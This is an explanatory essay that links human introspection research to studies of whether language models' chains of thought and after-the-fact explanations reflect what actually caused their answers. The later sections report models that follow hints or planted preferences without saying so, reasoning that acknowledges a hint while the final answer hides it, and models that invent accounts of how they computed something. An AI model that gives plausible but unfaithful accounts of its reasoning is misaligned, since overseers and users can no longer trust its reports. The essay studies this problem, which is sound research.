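The strongest evidence in the 1977 article was that readers of a job applicant's file explained their ratings no better than observers who had never seen it. Smith and Miller reanalysed that experiment the following year and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes. Newell and Shanks also credit the psychologist Peter White with exposing serious problems in the original methods.

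One difficulty is the use of averages. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers could calculate a factor's effect on a group but not on any individual. If spilled coffee put one reader off the applicant and endeared her to another, both might report this correctly, but their reports would cancel out in the average. The comparison therefore discarded the individual differences that a person should know more about than a stranger does.

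Later studies found that people could explain their own choices more accurately than observers could. Newell and Shanks cite experiments by Wright and Rip in 1981, Gavanski and Hoffman in 1987 and White in 1989, and conclude that Nisbett and Wilson went much too far in claiming that people do no better than observers. But Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that much of the research from this period had a weakness, because researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes of each option and adds up the results. If someone looks only at the price, researchers who make that assumption may misjudge how well she understands her own choices.

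Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes or two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered and said which shortcuts they had used.

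To check these reports, the researchers fitted models to each person's choices. In the standard model, a home's value is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is how the home scores on an attribute and w is how much the person cares about it, from −1 to 1. The probability of choosing home A over home B is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))), where β measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. The researchers also allowed for three shortcuts:

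- deciding on a single attribute and ignoring the rest;
- giving equal weight to every attribute that matters at all;
- noting only which option is better on each attribute, and not by how much.

These combine into six procedures, including the standard one with no shortcuts. For each person, the researchers calculated which procedure and weights best explained the 100 choices, with a penalty for more flexible models. When they tested the method on simulated choosers, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and usually identified the right shortcuts. Only 40 percent of the real participants had used the standard procedure.

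In the other two studies, each observer watched one chooser's decisions, clicked on the same options, and then reported how that person had chosen. The observers earned more for greater accuracy, while the choosers did not. This comparison is much tougher than the 1977 one, in which observers answered only hypothetical questions. The table gives the average correlation between reported and fitted weights. The observers' figures are the choosers' figures minus the gaps that Morris and colleagues report.

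| Choices | Choosers | Choosers' correlation | Observers' correlation | Choosers who got the whole procedure right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 237 | .80 | .63 | 35% |
| Homes, new set for each person | 251 | .86 | no observers | 36% |
| Films | 235 | .57 | .32 | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still .75 and .82 without them. Random guessing would have identified the whole procedure about 17 percent of the time, and choosers were 24 to 35 percent more likely than observers to get it right. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. They were almost exactly right about the procedure but expected an average correlation of only .44 for the weights.

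Accuracy varied enormously, from near perfect to worse than chance. People who considered themselves introspective did no better than others.

### What people were asked to report

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings and choice blindness arises because the studies asked different questions. People do best when researchers ask which attributes mattered, although their accuracy depends on how researchers ask. In an older study that Newell and Shanks describe, the weights 13 stockbrokers said they used correlated only .34 with the weights implied by their decisions. People seem to find it easier to recognize their weights than to state them. In another study they describe, doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts of the weights behind different doctors' decisions and picked the three most like their own. They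 included their own chart 48 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance, which they could not have done using only a theory of how doctors in general decide.

This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's suspicion that a person's account of her decisions adds little to an account of how the average person decides. It is weaker evidence that people have introspective access to their decision process. Someone who already knows that she hates traffic can report that it weighed heavily in her choice without having observed this happen, and Nisbett and Wilson always accepted that people know their own likes and dislikes. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains all of the choosers' advantage over observers, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. Morris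 and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle the matter.

Questions about procedure come closer to what Nisbett and Wilson said people could not observe. People answered these questions more accurately than both chance and the observers, but more than half were wrong about at least one shortcut, even with a description of each in front of them.

The evidence is least encouraging when an outside factor tips the choice, as the word pairs did in the detergent study. Morris and colleagues labelled every attribute they asked about. They also randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80 percent of the time, which removed the people most likely to show a position effect. Their good results for homes and films are therefore weak evidence on whether a shopper could tell that position had swayed her. As a harder test, they suggest using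 subtle visual cues to change how people choose, then asking them what changed.

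## Do AI systems' explanations of their own answers fail in the same way?

Researchers now routinely run something like the harder test that Morris and colleagues proposed, but on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give the model a question with something added that shouldn't affect the answer, check whether it does, and look for the addition in the model's explanation.

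Chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. A chain of thought can be logically sound and still be unfaithful if the model reached its answer because of something the text leaves out.

Asking a model for its reasons after it has answered closely resembles the stocking study, in which the interviewer asked shoppers to explain a choice they had already made. Most faithfulness experiments instead test the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. These experiments are less like the stocking study because each piece of text a model writes depends on the text before it, so a chain of thought can help to produce the answer, while an explanation requested afterwards cannot.

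### When the right answer is always in the same place

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the nearest counterpart to the stocking study in 2023. They showed models some example questions before the real one, and arranged the options so that the right answer to every example was A. The models then chose A more often on the real questions, but their chains of thought gave other reasons for choosing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the explanations in Turpin's experiments as mostly rationalizations. Unlike a pair of stockings' position on a table, which is no evidence of its quality, a run of As is some evidence for the answer, since it suggests that whoever wrote the questions favours A.

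In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 medical exam questions. Before each question, the models saw three examples in which the right answer was always B. When the right answer to the real question was not B, ChatGPT and Claude chose B 2 percent of the time and Gemini 1 percent. All three models were slightly more accurate with these examples than with examples that had no pattern.

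None of the explanations mentioned position, but position had hardly any influence on the answers. Each model wrongly chose B only once or twice, and those may have been ordinary mistakes. The result shows that these models rarely followed the pattern, but it provides almost no evidence about whether their explanations would have mentioned the pattern if they had followed it.

The position of the correct answer still affects some models' accuracy. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every question in a large general-knowledge test at A, then at B, C and D. When models saw five examples and answered immediately, accuracy varied with position by 57 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and by 2 points for GPT-5.2. When the examples included reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B's gap fell to about 6 points. DeepSeek models that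 reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias. But GPT-5.2's gap was 21 points on questions in Chinese.

These tests had a correct answer, but the shoppers' choice did not, because the stockings were identical. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, came closer to the stocking study by checking whether twelve models valued the same investment equally under two different labels. This was one of the checks the models did worst on, and changing an option's position could change the value a model gave it. But the models had to answer with a single label, so they gave no reasons to compare with the shoppers'.

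### Hints that go unmentioned

Explicit hints change more answers than position does, which makes it easier to measure how often models' explanations mention the influence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then answers them again with a hint that points to a wrong option. It switches to the hinted option 40 times, and its reasoning cites the hint as a basis for the answer in 10 of those, so its faithfulness rate is 25 percent. The other 60 answers don't count because the hint did not visibly change them. If only two answers had switched, the rate could only have been 0, 50 or 100 percent.

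In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a test of this kind, with six types of hint, on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so readers can't treat detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

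Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The rates ranged from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also suggests that reasoning and answers diverge on a large scale. But keywords are a crude measure, because reasoning can mention a hint without saying that it influenced the answer, and a short answer has less room to mention it at all. If the gap is real, these models are less like the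 shoppers than like the people in the Tübingen choice-blindness experiment who noticed a swap and didn't object.

In the medical study, Afolabi and colleagues also added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. Claude chose that option 80 percent of the time, ChatGPT 74 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Of Claude's explanations, 51 percent referred to this hint, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. The 51 percent figure isn't directly comparable with Chen's rate because it includes any explanations that reject the hint.

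In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues reported tests of 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They planted evidence of the user's political or ethical preferences, or of how expert or sceptical the user was. They put some of this evidence in the user's message and some in material the model had apparently retrieved with a tool, such as emails. The evidence was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it. One scenario concerned a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

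They counted the reasoning as open about the influence only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer. Their main measure can be written as

U = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision, and U is the share of all answers that follow the preference but whose reasoning does not record the decision. If F is 50 percent and V is 40 percent, U is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent.

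Every model recorded the decision less often when the preference had to be inferred. Every model also recorded it less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with a difference ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this difference.

Some chains of thought may have left out the planted preference because it made no difference to the answer, and those omissions need not be unfaithful. Overall, answers followed the preference between 43 and 58 percent of the time. Each scenario appeared with preferences for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would have followed the preference half the time. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the preference. This reduces the problem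 but doesn't remove it, because any extra material might prompt a model to take a side.

### Explanations requested afterwards

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 more closely resembles the shoppers' explanations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of the computations inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model adds the numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates roughly how large the sum is, while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. But when the model is asked how it got the answer, its explanation describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

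Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn arithmetic itself without such guidance. If so, its explanation comes from something like one of Nisbett and Wilson's causal theories. The researchers had evidence of the model's real process, while nobody had such evidence for the shoppers. But a single example can't show how often such explanations are wrong, and the tracing method captures only part of what a model computes, even for short questions.

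Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of a plainly false explanation. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Comșa and Shanahan consider this mimicry of how people describe writing.

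Comșa and Shanahan are more favourable to a case in which an older Gemini model estimated its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is. When the temperature was low, the model correctly inferred this from how consistent its responses had been. They call this a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report. But the model was inferring from outward evidence, which Nisbett and Wilson contrasted with introspective access. Its report was also wrong in an example at a high temperature.

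An explanation can also be right without showing any special self-knowledge. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders, then revealed the correct matches and asked what had led to each guess. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. That explanation is plausible, since the model had usually assigned a teenager's formal prose to an adult, but anyone who saw its guesses and the correct matches could have given it.

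### Comparing models with observers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues adapted Nisbett and Wilson's observer control for language models. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first using records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. This is a harder test than the 1977 version, because the observer was trained on the past behaviour of the particular model it was predicting.

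However, a model could predict its own answer without representing why it would give that answer. Other research has found no advantage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

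Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report how much weight they gave each attribute when making choices, much as Morris and colleagues had done with people. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without stating the weights in the training examples.

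The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned, and separately asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They asked the same questions of the original models, which served as observers because they had not learned the preferences. Common sense was little help because the weights were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The table shows how strongly the reports correlated with the learned weights.

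| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same model after practice at reporting | .74 | .75 |

The practice examples gave correct reports for half the characters, and the test used the other half. Practice also improved reports about choices for new characters, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The second result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because nobody had assigned these new characters random preferences, so common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports.

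The main result is good evidence that a model can report something its untrained counterpart can't guess, but it does not show how the model does so. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose by certain weights may also have trained it to state those weights without introspection.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (May 2026) turned this kind of doubt into a general objection. They argue that evidence of introspection must meet two conditions. The report must depend on internal states that cannot be worked out from the input alone, and it must come from a representation of those states, such as "my answer was a guess", not just from the model's ordinary processing. In their view, Binder's result meets only the first condition. They note that Plunkett's models may have been retrieving stored knowledge of their preferences, like someone who already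 knows she hates traffic.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added patterns of activity representing a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's internal state, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. The models Anthropic had released gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

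Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open-weight models that had done well on a version of the original test often reported these prompts as injections. Even when they had the option of reporting a manipulated prompt, they could not reliably tell the prompts from injections. Their success on the earlier test may therefore have come from detecting that something was unusual. Outside researchers did not have access to the Claude version that Lindsey tested, so the result may not apply to it.

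The earlier papers had partly answered this criticism by not claiming to have proved introspection in this strong sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls the ability highly unreliable and acknowledges that its experiments do not directly demonstrate representations of the model's own states. Someone deciding whether to trust an explanation may not need that kind of introspection. A doctor, for example, needs the model's stated reasons to be the ones that affected its answer, and needs the explanation to change if those reasons change. A model trained to report its weights accurately could meet that need for the decisions it was trained on, though perhaps not for others.

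### How far the comparison with people holds

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson to suggest that language models may show a structural counterpart of confabulation, giving plausible explanations disconnected from the real causes. The word "structural" is needed because human confabulation is sincere, and it is unclear what sincerity would mean for a model. But the paper overstates the human evidence when it describes people's reasons as proven fabrications, because the stocking study did not show that shoppers were wrong to say they had compared quality.

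In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare the two more carefully, noting that both human explanations and chains of thought can be convincing without representing the process that produced the outcome. They mention Smith and Miller's objection that group averages cannot show what any individual knew, but reply that they need only the weaker claim that a coherent report may be inaccurate. That claim is sound whether or not Nisbett and Wilson were right about people, because the hint experiments support it directly.

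Others cite the 1977 paper while arguing that models may have some self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues contrast it with Morris and colleagues' more favourable results and treat the accuracy of self-reports as something to measure and improve. Comșa and Shanahan cite it among accounts on which people understand themselves much as they understand others. If human introspection works that way, it is not so different from a model's inference about its own temperature.

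The most important difference from the shoppers' explanations is that a chain of thought can help cause the answer. Li's small model became much less sensitive to position when it reasoned first, so the reasoning probably influenced its answers. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, Young reports, the effect on Claude models' answers differed greatly between tasks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also cites a 2026 finding that models sometimes settle on an answer early but keep writing reasoning.

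The dispute over proximal and distal causes arises here too. A hint that points to B might lead a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then determine its answer. In its chain of thought, the model would accurately report the proximal cause (the arguments) but leave out the distal one (the hint), as Newell and Shanks think the shoppers did. But if the hint is wrong, a reader who sees only the arguments won't know that the hint prompted them, which would give her reason to distrust them.

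Researchers can also rerun a model on the same question with one factor changed and no memory of the first attempt. The interviewer could not show a shopper the same stockings in a different order and have her choose as if for the first time. Reruns largely avoid Smith and Miller's objection, because researchers can see how a factor changed one model's answer to one question. If the model's answers vary by chance, researchers can run each version of the question many times.

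Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the model's internal state. When a model answers that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, it appears to identify Texas as an intermediate step. Anthropic replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. The same methods can reveal when a model has made up the steps it reports. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step inside the model. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they sometimes found no sign of a calculation. In 2025, this analysis took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, so it was impractical for checking a long chain of thought.
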